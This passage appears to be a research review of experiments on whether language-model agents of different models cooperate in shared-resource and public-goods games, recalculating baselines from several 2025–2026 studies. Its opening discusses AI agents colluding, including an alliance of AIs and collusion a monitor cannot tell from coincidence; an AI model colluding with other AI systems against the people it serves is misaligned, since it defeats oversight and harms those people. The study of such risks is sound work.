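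Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building AI as many separate services, claims in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can readily prevent collusion among even superintelligent question-answering systems. He asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for a completely self-interested AI, so he focuses on what each AI would gain and risk by colluding rather than on how alike the AIs are. AIs with incompatible goals are also rivals, and to collude, each would have to expect the others to share the gains afterwards. The criminals in the forum post's alibi analogy already have a common interest in matching their stories, so the analogy assumes the part of the argument that Drexler disputes.

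The two sides may also be talking about different things. The January 2026 paper points out that similar training can make agents act alike without coordination, and that an outside monitor can hardly distinguish this from actual coordination. Buyers pay too much in either case. But if the agents act alike only by coincidence, the high prices may end when conditions change, whereas agents that are responding to each other can adjust their prices.

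### The games measure responses to a prompt

The fourth view casts doubt on the evidence for the other three. If an agent's moves depend mainly on the wording of its prompt, differences between single-model and mixed groups are weak evidence of how the models would behave outside the game.

One version of this argument is that agents follow the story in the prompt rather than the payoffs in the program. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 540 agents, running on Claude, Llama or Nova, harvested from a resource. For 141 of them, taking a lot was the only way to stay solvent and harmed no one else. None of the 540 took the maximum throughout, and between 22% and 32% of the agents that had to earn enough to survive went broke. These results are consistent with agents acting out a cooperative script, although the pilot can't rule out other explanations. Such agents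 would look cooperative in any game whose description suggested cooperation.

Another version is that group results may not reveal the rules that individual agents follow. In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' experiment, cooperation in groups of Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did in groups of people. But individual agents differed from each other much less than people do, and they responded differently to their neighbours' moves. As with the fishers that always catch 10 tons, a group's average is then a poor guide to what happens when the agents' partners change.

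Both studies test whether language models can stand in for people, not how AI agents will treat each other. An experiment on AI agents can be sound even if the agents don't behave like humans. Indifference to payoffs is a more serious problem, because payoffs define a social dilemma.

The rules models use to judge reputation also depend on the prompt. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), two models with a basic prompt judged almost entirely by Scoring. When the prompt added background information, such as the aim of finding norms that resist free riding, they became more willing to approve of refusing help to those with bad reputations. Pires and colleagues moved the models they tested the other way, towards Scoring, by telling them to maximise cooperation. Prompts can shift models in either direction, so a developer's wording could create or remove the disagreement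 between model P and model Q.

Vallinder's informal trials suggest that prompting has limits. GPT-4o agents cooperated when he told them to, and also when he gave all of them the personality he expected to be most cooperative. Milder reminders that cooperation tends to be repaid had surprisingly little effect, and no prompt made GPT-4o groups improve from one generation to the next. The three models also behaved differently under identical prompts, so the prompt isn't the only influence. Hughes added in the same interview that a general instruction to be cooperative doesn't help much, because an agent still has to work out what counts as cooperative in each situation.

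### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is about how much mixing affects cooperation. If mixing itself weakens cooperation, mixed groups should usually cooperate less than the matched baseline, even when every member cooperates well with its own copies. If the effect depends on which models are in the group, some mixes should cooperate less than the baseline and others more, with no general tendency. Those who think the games measure responses to prompts would expect either result to change with the wording.

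The views also differ on the cause of any shortfall in cooperation. It could come from disagreement about fairness or reputation, from fixed habits that combine badly, or from agents that treat unfamiliar partners differently. Each cause suggests a different remedy. For example, shared standards would help with disagreement but not with a model that always takes 20 tons of fish.

If mixing models harms cooperation by removing shared conventions, it may also harm collusion, which is the collusion-versus-conflict tradeoff. But mixing could reduce cooperation without doing much to prevent collusion, because two sellers who can see each other's prices need to agree on very little to collude, while players in a donor game must agree as a group on who deserves help.

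The views also differ on whether these results transfer to AI agents that manage money or infrastructure for people. The alliance described in the forum post would involve AIs that predict each other far better than the agents in these games can, with stakes that no game reproduces. If agents respond mostly to the wording of a prompt, a measured effect of mixing might not hold under other prompts.

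## Does a mixed group do worse than its members' own groups?

Few experiments compare a mixed group, under the same rules, with its matched baseline, the seat-weighted average of its members' single-model scores. In those that do, mixed groups mostly score below this baseline when success requires every member to cooperate. In the fishery, however, most of the shortfall would appear even if no agent responded to its partners. Better evidence that mixing itself does some harm comes from a survival game in which agents have to time their moves together.

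### Strong and weak models sharing a lake

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the GovSim fishery and added groups that mixed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a stronger model, either DeepSeek-V3 or OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. All three models date from 2024.

The two stronger models did almost equally well in single-model groups. Five DeepSeek-V3 agents kept fish in the lake for all 12 months and caught 119.4 tons each, and five GPT-4-turbo agents caught 120 tons each, the most the lake allows. Five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied it.

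For a group of four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the matched baseline is therefore (4 × 12 + 1) / 5 = 9.8 months of survival and (4 × 119.4 + 20) / 5 = 99.5 tons per agent. The table below also gives a second prediction based on fixed habits, in which every strong agent tries to take 10 tons a month and every GPT-4o-mini agent tries to take 20, whatever the others say or do. With four strong agents and one weak one, the lake is empty in month 3, as in the earlier example of a single heavy user. With three strong agents and two weak ones, the group takes 70 tons in month 1, the remaining 30 grow back to 60, and the group takes all 60 in month 2.

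| Group | Months: observed | Months: baseline | Months: fixed habits | Tons per agent: observed | Tons: baseline | Tons: fixed habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 9.8 | 3 | 95.9 | 99.5 | 32 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 7.6 | 2 | 43.1 | 79.6 | 26 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 5.4 | 2 | 24.0 | 59.8 | 24 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2 | 23.6 | 39.9 | 22 |
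| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 9.8 | 3 | 32.3 | 100.0 | 32 |

All five mixes caught less per agent than their baselines. The group with four DeepSeek agents fell short by 3.6 tons, which is within the variation between its runs. The other four mixes fell short by 16 to 68 tons. But three of those four caught almost exactly what we would expect if each agent kept the same habits in any group, so their low catches can be explained without assuming that any agent became less cooperative around unfamiliar partners.

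The survival times fit less well. The two groups with mostly GPT-4o-mini agents lasted 1.0 and 1.3 months, not the 2 months that fixed habits would have given them, so some agents must have taken more in the first month than the 10 or 20 tons assumed here. Those agents can't have been reacting to their partners, because the first harvest takes place before anyone has talked or seen anyone else's catch.

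These numbers come from very few runs. Curvo and colleagues write that they ran their new experiments five times, but a note to their table of running times gives three, and the results fit three. Survival is measured in whole months, so an average over five runs must be a multiple of 0.2, and 6.3, 1.3 and 3.7 are not. The text also reports that the group with three DeepSeek agents lasted 3, 4 and 12 months in separate runs, an average of 6.3. At least one of the catches is slightly off as well. A lake of 100 tons can't give five agents more than 20 tons each in one month, but the group with two DeepSeek agents is listed at 24.0. That error is small compared with a shortfall of 36 tons.

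### What the conversations changed

Agents in the group with four DeepSeek agents caught 95.9 tons each, three times the catch predicted if agents' habits were fixed. Curvo and colleagues attribute this to the agents' conversations. After GPT-4o-mini overfished in month 1, the DeepSeek agents proposed a limit of 10 tons, which GPT-4o-mini accepted and kept to.

One of the conversations they print shows this, but also shows that the limit was too high. An agent called Kate, running on DeepSeek-V3, argued that catches of 10 tons each would leave 50 tons, which would double back to 100. That is true of a full lake, but this group had just taken 60 tons, so the lake had recovered only to 80. At 10 tons each, it would have dropped to 60 and then to 20, and been empty in month 4, with a total catch of 36 tons per agent.

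Persuading the small model was therefore not enough, because at least one agent had to catch less than 10 tons a month until the lake refilled. In the printed example, one DeepSeek agent took only 6 tons in month 2, and Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents cut their own catches when the lake was in danger. If agents do this quickly, an early mistake reduces the total catch very little. A group that takes 60 tons in month 1, 30 in month 2 and 50 in every later month catches 118 tons per agent over the year.

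The GPT-4-turbo groups seem to have failed at this step. Their average and spread imply runs of 3, 4 and 4 months, and 69% of their catches were above the sustainable level. We would expect roughly this if everyone agreed on 10 tons and never went lower, or if nobody changed anything. Curvo and colleagues say that GPT-4o-mini cut its catch to a sustainable level with either strong model. That is hard to reconcile with the lake emptying within four months in every GPT-4-turbo run.

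This contrast seems more informative to me than the baseline comparison.

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo both had almost perfect records in groups of their own copies. With the same weak partner, DeepSeek-V3's group kept the lake going for a year, while GPT-4-turbo's group lost it in about four months. Huynh and colleagues' argument about self-play would explain this if GPT-4-turbo was following a 10-ton rule that happens to suit a full lake, while DeepSeek-V3 was responding to how much fish was left. With only three runs per group, this explanation is tentative. Mixing developers doesn't explain the collapse, since the group that collapsed contained only OpenAI models and the group that survived combined models from two developers.

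The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of talking. Curvo and colleagues ran no mixed groups without conversation, and their agents also heard every catch announced and could have responded to that without talking. Piatti and colleagues switched off conversation, but only in single-model groups. Differences in ability between models are another complication. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a later GovSim study, uses a single model for each team because unequal ability might by itself produce leadership, deference or exploitation.

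It would help to repeat the mixed run of four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent with conversation turned off. It would also help to let mixed groups talk before the first harvest, because the groups with mostly GPT-4o-mini agents had usually emptied the lake before anyone could object.

GPT-4o-mini's overfishing also depended on the prompt. When Curvo and colleagues added the sentence from the original study that states the sustainable amount, five GPT-4o-mini agents lasted all 12 months and caught the maximum of 120 tons each. Five GPT-4o-mini agents also lasted 12 months in a version with the same arithmetic in which housemates remove trash from a shared home. With the extra sentence, every mix in the table would have a baseline of about 120 tons, with no weak member to lower it. This supports the view that the games partly measure how models respond to a prompt.

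### Five models in one orchard

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in games without conversation. Five agents move around a grid, see only the squares near them, and score only for the apples they eat themselves. In the cleaning game, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough, and cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the harvest game, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch that the agents strip bare produces nothing more.

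The agents also have to discover hidden rules: which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste in the cleaning game, and the reward for each colour of apple at each stage of ripeness in the harvest game. The map and the rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, and each agent carries a short list of its own lessons from one trial to the next.

Eight models first played in single-model teams of five copies. Five of the eight then formed one mixed team, with one seat each: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, and the open models GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The mixed team played the same three combinations of map and rules as the single-model teams, and its models changed seats between combinations. This makes the comparison better controlled than most, but it covers only one mix and three episodes per game.

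Copies of one model often failed to cooperate in these games. In the cleaning game, teams of nearly every model concentrated the work in fewer agents over the five trials. In one team of agents running on GPT-6-Luna, another OpenAI model, an agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples in a trial without cleaning, while another copy had cleared 49 squares and eaten nothing. Claude's teams shared the cleaning most widely and earned the most.

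Together, the five models in the mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude kept cleaning, and its share of the cleaning grew from trial to trial, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. Claude's agent recorded in its notes that one of the others never cleaned, but it continued to clean. Claude earned far less than it did among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

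A mixed team can beat four of its five members' own teams and still fall below its matched baseline, the average of all five. If Claude's team averaged 50 apples and the other four teams 10 each, the baseline would be 18, so a mixed team that averaged 12 would beat four teams but not the baseline. Guo and colleagues give the cleaning returns only as charts, so the safest reading is that the mix did well compared with most of its members' teams and worse than the best one.

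A separate test suggests that Claude's agent may have kept cleaning because it would have earned even less otherwise, rather than out of altruism. Guo and colleagues filled all five seats with GPT-6-Luna and told some agents to care about the group and the rest to care only about their own score. In the cleaning game, one group-minded agent among four selfish ones earned more than selfish agents did when everyone was selfish, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. In the harvest game, selfish agents earned more than group-minded ones however many of the others held back.

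The mixed team did badly in the harvest game. It emptied the orchard as quickly as the weaker models' own teams did, and far earlier than Claude's team. Here the single-model returns are available as numbers:

| Model | Points per agent in its own team | Points per apple |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 |
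| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 |

The matched baseline is the average of the five returns, 10.1 points. In the mixed team, Claude's return fell to the others' level, and some of the other models earned slightly more than in their own teams. If all five earned about 9.3, the average of the four weaker models alone, the mix would be about 8% below its baseline, a much smaller gap than one might expect from the orchard's shorter life.

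One reason is that restraint accounts for less than half of Claude's advantage. In their own teams, Claude's agents ate about 16 apples each, while the other four models' agents ate about 14 (points divided by points per apple). The rest came from timing, because Claude's agents picked 72% of their apples at the stage that paid best. In the mixed team, Claude still picked apples at that stage but no longer left any to regrow, and one of its lessons was "Apples held back mostly go to others."

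Claude agents playing only with their own copies reached nearly the same conclusion. Their orchard lasted longest in the second trial, and from the third trial on, almost all of them decided that saving apples was not worthwhile because the others would strip the patches anyway. The agents knew each other only by letter names, so a Claude agent could respond to what its partners did but had no direct way to know which models they ran on. Claude seems to have concluded that saving was not worthwhile sooner in the mixed team than among its copies.

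### Tasks that need several agents at once

In the survival game of Tessera and colleagues, agents gain little by leaving joint work to others, because only those that take part earn the bonus. Failures are therefore closer to miscoordination than to free-riding. Three agents explore, craft and fight in a large world, and they can send each other messages. Some tasks need two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step, and others need one agent to finish what another has started within a short time. Each agent specialises as a warrior, forager or miner. On the hard setting that the researchers used for mixed teams, an agent attempting another specialist's work succeeds only 10% of the time.

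Tessera and colleagues compared six mixed teams with their matched baselines, scoring joint tasks and ordinary tasks separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward. Adding their reported differences to the baselines gives the coordination scores below. Gemma is Google's family of open models.

| Warrior, forager, miner | Coordination: baseline | Coordination: mixed team | Change in ordinary-task score |
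|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 7.2 | 5.9 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B | 9.6 | 7.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B | 6.7 | 3.7 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 11.9 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 8.6 | +1.0 |

All six teams coordinated worse than their baselines, by an average of 3.3 points, or about a third of the average baseline. Five of the six did better on ordinary tasks, and the average gain was 1.1 points. The scoring helps explain the gain, because a team earns the reward for an ordinary achievement if any member manages it, so models with different strengths can earn more of these rewards as a team. Joint tasks, by contrast, need every participant to do its part.

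Uneven skill would therefore cause some coordination loss by itself. Suppose a task needs all three agents, and each model does its part with a fixed probability. Three copies of one model succeed with probability *p*³, while three different models succeed with probability *p* × *q* × *r*. That is the geometric mean of the success rates of the models' own teams, which is never larger than their ordinary average. If the coordination scores are treated as success rates, this effect predicts an average loss of about 0.9 points, but the observed loss was 3.3. For the team of GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, the predicted loss is 0.3 points and the actual loss was 3.0. The calculation is crude because the scores combine many kinds of tasks, but uneven skill alone seems insufficient to explain the loss.

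Role assignment may explain more of the loss from mixing. The last two teams in the table contain the same three models, and the coordination score rose from 5.0 to 8.6 when Gemini moved from warrior to miner, a larger difference than the average loss from mixing. In a single-model team, copies of the model fill all three roles, so the score averages over good and bad fits, while a mixed team's score reflects only one arrangement. Running every mixed line-up in all six arrangements would show how much of the loss remains after averaging over role assignments.

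Chance is a less likely explanation for the direction of the result. Most of the mixed teams played only ten episodes, and four of the six baselines depend on Gemini's own coordination score of 17.5, which has a 95% confidence interval of 13.5 to 21.5. Even if the true score were 13.5, those four baselines would each drop by only 1.3 points, and all four mixed teams would still score below them. The size of the loss is much less certain, and Tessera and colleagues treat the six teams as initial evidence.

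They suggest that agents in mixed teams may have to reconcile different communication conventions and planning horizons. Their other experiments make this plausible. Teams rely heavily on messages. Without them, the coordination score of Gemini's own team fell from 17.5 to 5.3, and that of Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8 to 3.8. The two models also differ in what they write in their messages and private notes. About 36% of Gemini's messages dealt with timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's, and 69% of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, compared with 33% of Gemma's. An agent that plans turn by turn may do poorly with a partner that doesn't announce when it will act.

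The all-Gemma team, whose members share a developer, had the smallest loss, which fits this explanation but is a single case. A direct test would be to give a mixed team a shared message format that specifies a target, each agent's role and a time to act, and see whether the loss shrinks. If it did, the loss would come from missing conventions that developers could agree on in advance.

### The donor game

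The published evidence on the donor game appears to come from single-model populations. The closest to an exception is Vallinder's informal run with an equal mix of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. The mix did little better than GPT-4o alone, so it probably scored well below its matched baseline, but he didn't report the scores or the number of runs.

Even a careful version of this experiment would be easy to misread. Gifts double and the gains compound, so a mixed population can fall far below its matched baseline even if no agent changes its behavior. For example, if one kind of agent always gives 75% of its holdings and another always gives 45%, groups of each kind alone end with averages of about 3,480 and 259 units. The matched baseline for an equal mix is therefore about 1,870, but with random pairing the mixed population averages only about 850. The generous agents end with about 710 units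 each and the stingy ones with about 990.

A study of a mixed donor game should therefore compare the share of holdings that agents give away, as well as their final holdings. In this example the average share is 60% in both the mix and the baseline, which correctly reflects that no agent changed its behaviour.

Real agents would adjust, but whether they adjusted in the right direction would depend on what they expected of each other. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a related game in which two agents simultaneously decide whether to help each other, then move on to new partners. One agent, running on a DeepSeek reasoning model, worked out that refusing to help would gain it 1 point immediately but cut its later payoffs from 5 to 0 per round by giving it a bad reputation. That reasoning is sound only if the other agents refuse to help those who have refused. If its partners ran on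 models that judge reputations by another rule, the same reasoning could lead it to help agents that never reward it, or to lose its good reputation for a refusal it considered fair.

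## How one kind of partner can sink or rescue a group, and which models then spread

The fishery, orchard and survival experiments include only a few mixed line-ups. Huynh and colleagues tested many more in October 2026, in 1,500 games that covered every pairing of five models and every split of the seats between them. Their game uses simple arithmetic, so readers can often work out which payment made a group fail or kept it from failing.

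### A target with no margin

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees all six payments. The group needs 120 units by the end. If it gets there, the players keep whatever they haven't paid. If it falls short, a lottery destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*, which the players know from the start. A player who pays *x* units in total can therefore expect:

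40 − *x* if the pool reaches 120

(1 − *p*) × (40 − *x*) if the pool falls short

The fair share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If every player contributes exactly this, each keeps 20 units for certain. If no one contributes, each keeps 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth 20 on average when *p* is 0.5. The group does best to contribute nothing when the risk *p* is below 0.5, and exactly 120 units when it is above 0.5.

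Self-interested players also have a reason to remove any safety margin. Payments come in steps of 2, so a pool that exceeds the 120-unit target holds at least 122, and someone could have paid 2 less without endangering the target. Huynh and colleagues prove that, at any risk below 100%, every equilibrium that reaches the target hits it exactly, where an equilibrium is a situation in which no player gains by changing only its own payments.

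A group on course to hit the target exactly will fail if one player misses one payment. Suppose *p* is 0.9, five players pay 20 each, and the sixth skips its last payment. The pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target. Each of the five now expects 0.1 × 20 = 2 units instead of 20, and the sixth expects 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. The sixth player kept 2 extra units by skipping, but its expected payoff fell by almost 18.

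The sixth player still earns more than its partners. All six share the same pool and the same lottery, so the gap between two players' expected payoffs is the difference between their payments, multiplied by 1 − *p* if the group missed the target. The player who pays least therefore has the highest expected payoff in the group, even when its low payment made the group fail.

### Five models among their own copies

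Huynh and colleagues tested five models of the kind a firm might use to run many agents at once: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. Each model played 110 games with copies of itself, ten at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. A player that always did what was best for the group would average 25.5 units across these games.

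| Model | Units paid per agent at zero risk | Games reaching the target (%) | Expected payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100 | 5.0 |

Almost every Gemini agent paid 2 in all ten rounds. Qwen agents mostly paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which leaves a group 12 units short. All their groups would have reached the target if each agent had repeated its previous move. Grok groups reached the target well before the end, but their agents continued to pay. These groups succeeded as often as Gemini's, but their agents kept only a quarter as much.

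### Payments that ignore the risk

The best total payment jumps from 0 to 20 as the risk passes 0.5, but four of the five models changed their payments by at most 0.2 units. The fifth, Grok, overpaid heavily, and its payments rose with the risk in only some runs. People who played an earlier version with the same rules reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

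Caution could explain some of this, since a strongly risk-averse player may prefer a guaranteed 20 units to an option with a one-in-ten chance of ending with nothing. But at zero risk a payment only loses money, and every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid. Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default, meaning that the payment stays nearly flat as the risk changes.

The standard prompt calls the pool a "climate account", states that the group "must" reach the target, and hints twice at an equal split. Removing the loaded words changed little, and Claude, Gemini and Qwen still paid 18 to 20 units at zero risk. Adding a statement that only the agent's own cash mattered had a much bigger effect, cutting zero-risk payments to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, though Grok still paid 36.7.

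Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its contribution to the size of the risk, as a calculating player would, giving 7.7 units at a risk of 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9. Claude and Gemini went back to about 20 units as soon as there was any risk.

In separate calls that had no effect on the game, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their payments in the game stayed the same.

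These defaults do change with the partners. In another 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. For the four models other than Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in total payments across games in which the partners always paid 0, always paid 2 or always paid 4. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, but would have explained half for a perfect player. Gemini's default, for example, seems to be to pay 2 until the outcome is settled and then stop.

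When Qwen agents played with partners who never paid, the target was out of reach by about round 6, but the agents paid another 12 units on average after that. The prompt doesn't show the running total, so some of this waste may come from poor arithmetic.

### One partner that stops paying

In the mixed games, agents from two models filled the six seats, and the risk was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The table combines the three risk levels and shows the results when Qwen agents joined each of the other models.

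| Model | Six copies: success rate | Five copies and one Qwen agent | One copy and five Qwen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 30 of 30 games | 7 of 30 games |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 11 of 30 games | 0 of 30 games |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 9 of 30 games | 1 of 30 games |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 30 of 30 games | 25 of 30 games |

All-Gemini groups never failed, but a single Qwen agent made them fail almost two-thirds of the time. Five Gemini agents contribute 100 units in total. A Qwen agent that contributes 2 units per round for nine rounds and then stops adds 18, so the group ends at 118.

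Most of the failures come from the last round. When the pool stood at exactly 108 with one round left, and the group needed one more fair share from everyone, Qwen agents contributed nothing in 92% of 598 decisions, compared with 0.1% of 956 for Gemini agents. Qwen agents contributed nothing just as often when the others' contributions were already enough, so they seem to respond to the round number rather than the state of the pool. Of the 323 failed mixed groups that contained a Qwen agent, 298 would have reached the target if the Qwen agents had contributed 2 instead of 0 in the last round and everyone else had contributed the same amount as before.

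Claude groups coped with the same partner because they usually contributed slightly more than necessary. Five Claude agents contributing about 21 units each bring in 105, and the partner's 18 makes 123. With reliable partners, the extra contributions are wasted. At a risk of 0.9, Claude agents grouped with their own copies had an expected payoff of 18.9 units each, about one unit less than Gemini agents. With one Qwen agent in the group, the expected payoff was 18.6 for Claude agents and 9.2 for Gemini agents. A developer who tuned a model only against copies of itself would have removed the extra contributions that protected the Claude groups.

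### One partner that pays too much

Groups of five Qwen agents and one Grok agent reached the target in 25 of 30 games, while groups of six Qwen agents never reached it at the same risk levels. The five Qwen agents contributed about 19 units each, or 95 in total, so the Grok agent had to contribute about 25, well over its fair share.

At a risk of 0.9, the Qwen agents in these groups had an expected payoff of 13.5 units each, about six times their expected payoff in an all-Qwen group. The Grok agent that rescued the group gained less. Its expected payoff was 8.8 units, compared with 2.6 in an all-Grok group.

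Luna, Gemini and Claude agents paid less as the number of Grok agents in the group rose, but Qwen agents didn't. Luna agents paid 18.7 units each with one Grok partner, and a single Luna agent with five Grok partners paid 10.5. Over the same range, Gemini's payments fell from 19.5 to 14.6 and Claude's from 20.9 to 16.1.

Not all of this is free-riding in the ordinary sense. Claude and Gemini agents made about 90% of their savings after the pool had reached 120, when further payments could not help anyone. Luna agents made about two-thirds of theirs while the group still needed money. In a group with five Grok agents at a risk of 0.9, a lone Luna agent had an expected payoff of 30.6 units, compared with 5.8 for each of its partners.

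Luna's willingness to let others pay can also backfire. In the last round, Luna agents skipped only 2% of the time when the target depended on their payment, but 53% of the time when the others' fair shares would have been enough. For example, if the pool stands at 110 before the last round, five payments of 2 are enough to reach the target, so any one agent can safely skip. But if two agents skip, the group ends at 118 and misses the target. All-Luna groups that were exactly on pace before the last round reached the target in 92% of 99 games, while those ahead of pace reached it in only 27% of 26 games.

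Groups of five Luna agents and one Claude agent reached the target in 53% of games, less often than groups of six Luna agents. This is probably because Claude tends to pay a little extra, which puts the group ahead of pace, and each Luna agent then leaves the last payment to somebody else.

### Does mixing itself cause failure?

The matched baseline for a pair's success rate is the average of the two models' own rates, because each pair played every split of seats equally often. Huynh and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it can be made from their counts.

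| Pair | Mixed groups reaching the target (%) | Matched baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Grok | 93 | 50 |
| Claude and Qwen | 73 | 50 |
| Luna and Grok | 95 | 89 |
| Gemini and Luna | 91 | 89 |
| Claude and Grok | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini and Grok | 100 | 100 |
| Claude and Gemini | 99 | 100 |
| Claude and Luna | 73 | 89 |
| Luna and Qwen | 10 | 39 |
| Gemini and Qwen | 9 | 50 |
| All ten pairs | 74 | 76 |

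On average, mixing made almost no difference, but individual pairs changed by more than 40 points in both directions. Qwen was in both the pair that gained most and the pair that lost most. This is consistent with the result depending on which models are in the group, and it counts against the idea that unfamiliar partners generally cooperate less.

The worst result can also occur without any agent changing its behavior in mixed groups. As in the fishery, a threshold turns a small difference in behavior into a large difference in outcomes. If Gemini agents always pay 20 and Qwen agents always pay 18, every group that contains a Qwen agent falls short. The predicted success rate is therefore 0%, and the observed rate was 9%.

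When agents adjusted, they sometimes helped their group. At 21 units per Claude agent and 18 per Qwen agent, a group would need at least four Claude agents to reach 120. Groups with three Claude agents still succeeded in 77% of games, and groups with two in 70%.

This conclusion may not hold in other games, because this one gives conflicting conventions little chance to matter. Every agent reads in its prompt that the target comes to 2 units per player per round, and most play close to that. The agents can't talk and don't have to judge each other's reputations. Models that disagree about what is fair would find it harder to cooperate in a game without such an obvious answer. These results also don't explain the losses in Tessera and colleagues' survival game, where agents had to coordinate the timing of their moves.

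The habits also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues deleted the two hints about an equal split, Qwen agents in self-play paid 34.7 units on average instead of 18.4, and their groups reached the target. In one of two rewordings that kept every rule, Grok agents paid 20.6 units instead of 35.1. With those prompts, Qwen might have rescued mixed groups, and Grok might not have paid enough to make up for its partners. This is untested, because Huynh and colleagues ran the mixed games only with the standard prompt. The result supports the composition view within one prompt, but a developer couldn't use it to predict what the same models would do under another.

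The design has other limits. Each combination of pair, split and risk level had ten games, and the 95% interval for five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent runs from 20% to 53%. Each model's agents sat in adjacent positions that stayed fixed within a combination, so an effect of position could be mistaken for an effect of the mix. No group contained more than two models. Reaching the target is also a poor measure of welfare at a risk of 0.1, where a group does better by contributing nothing.

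### Copying the higher earners

Huynh and colleagues then used the average payoffs from the games to calculate which of the five models would spread if agents switched to whichever model earned more. They ran no new games for this.

In the calculation, an agent compares its earnings with those of another agent chosen at random and may switch to that agent's model. The chance of switching is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is how many more units the other agent earns. The chance is 50% if they earn the same, 73% if the other agent earns 1 unit more, and over 99% if it earns 5 units more. A new model enters rarely, as a single agent, and either takes over the population or dies out before the next one arrives. The calculation gives the share of time that each model makes up the whole population in the long run.

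Huynh and colleagues ran this in groups of six players, with populations of six and 30. The population of six forms a single group, while in the population of 30, each agent's five partners are drawn at random from the other 29.

In the population of six, agents compare themselves only with members of their own group, so the model that contributes least relative to its partners has the advantage. That model is Qwen, which dominated the population 89% of the time at a risk of 0.1, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 0.9. At a risk of 0.9, the population that selection produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random.

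Those two percentages are the models' self-play success rates, weighted by the share of time each model holds the population, not results of mixed games. At a risk of 0.9, Gemini has a 23% share and a self-play success rate of 100%, while Luna has a 29% share and a success rate of 80%. Qwen adds nothing because its groups always fail.

Earnings fall less than success does. At a risk of 0.9, expected earnings in the selected population were 10.6 units per agent, compared with 12.0 for a random choice. At a risk of 0.1 they were higher, at 19.5 units against 17.0. Selection spreads Qwen, but it also removes Grok, which wastes most of its money.

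### Why a larger population reverses the result

Gemini dominated the population of 30 almost all of the time at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. The reversal comes from whom agents compare themselves with. Suppose every agent runs on Gemini, the risk is 0.9, and one agent switches to Qwen.

| | Population of 6 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of the lone Qwen agent | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Average expected payoff of the Gemini agents | 9.2 | 18.1 |
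| Chance that Qwen takes over | 26% | practically 0% |
| Chance if payoffs made no difference | 17% | 3% |

In the population of six, the Qwen agent reduces everyone's earnings by more than half, including its own. But it still earns 0.4 units more than the only agents it can be compared with, so the others are slightly more likely to copy it than it is to copy them.

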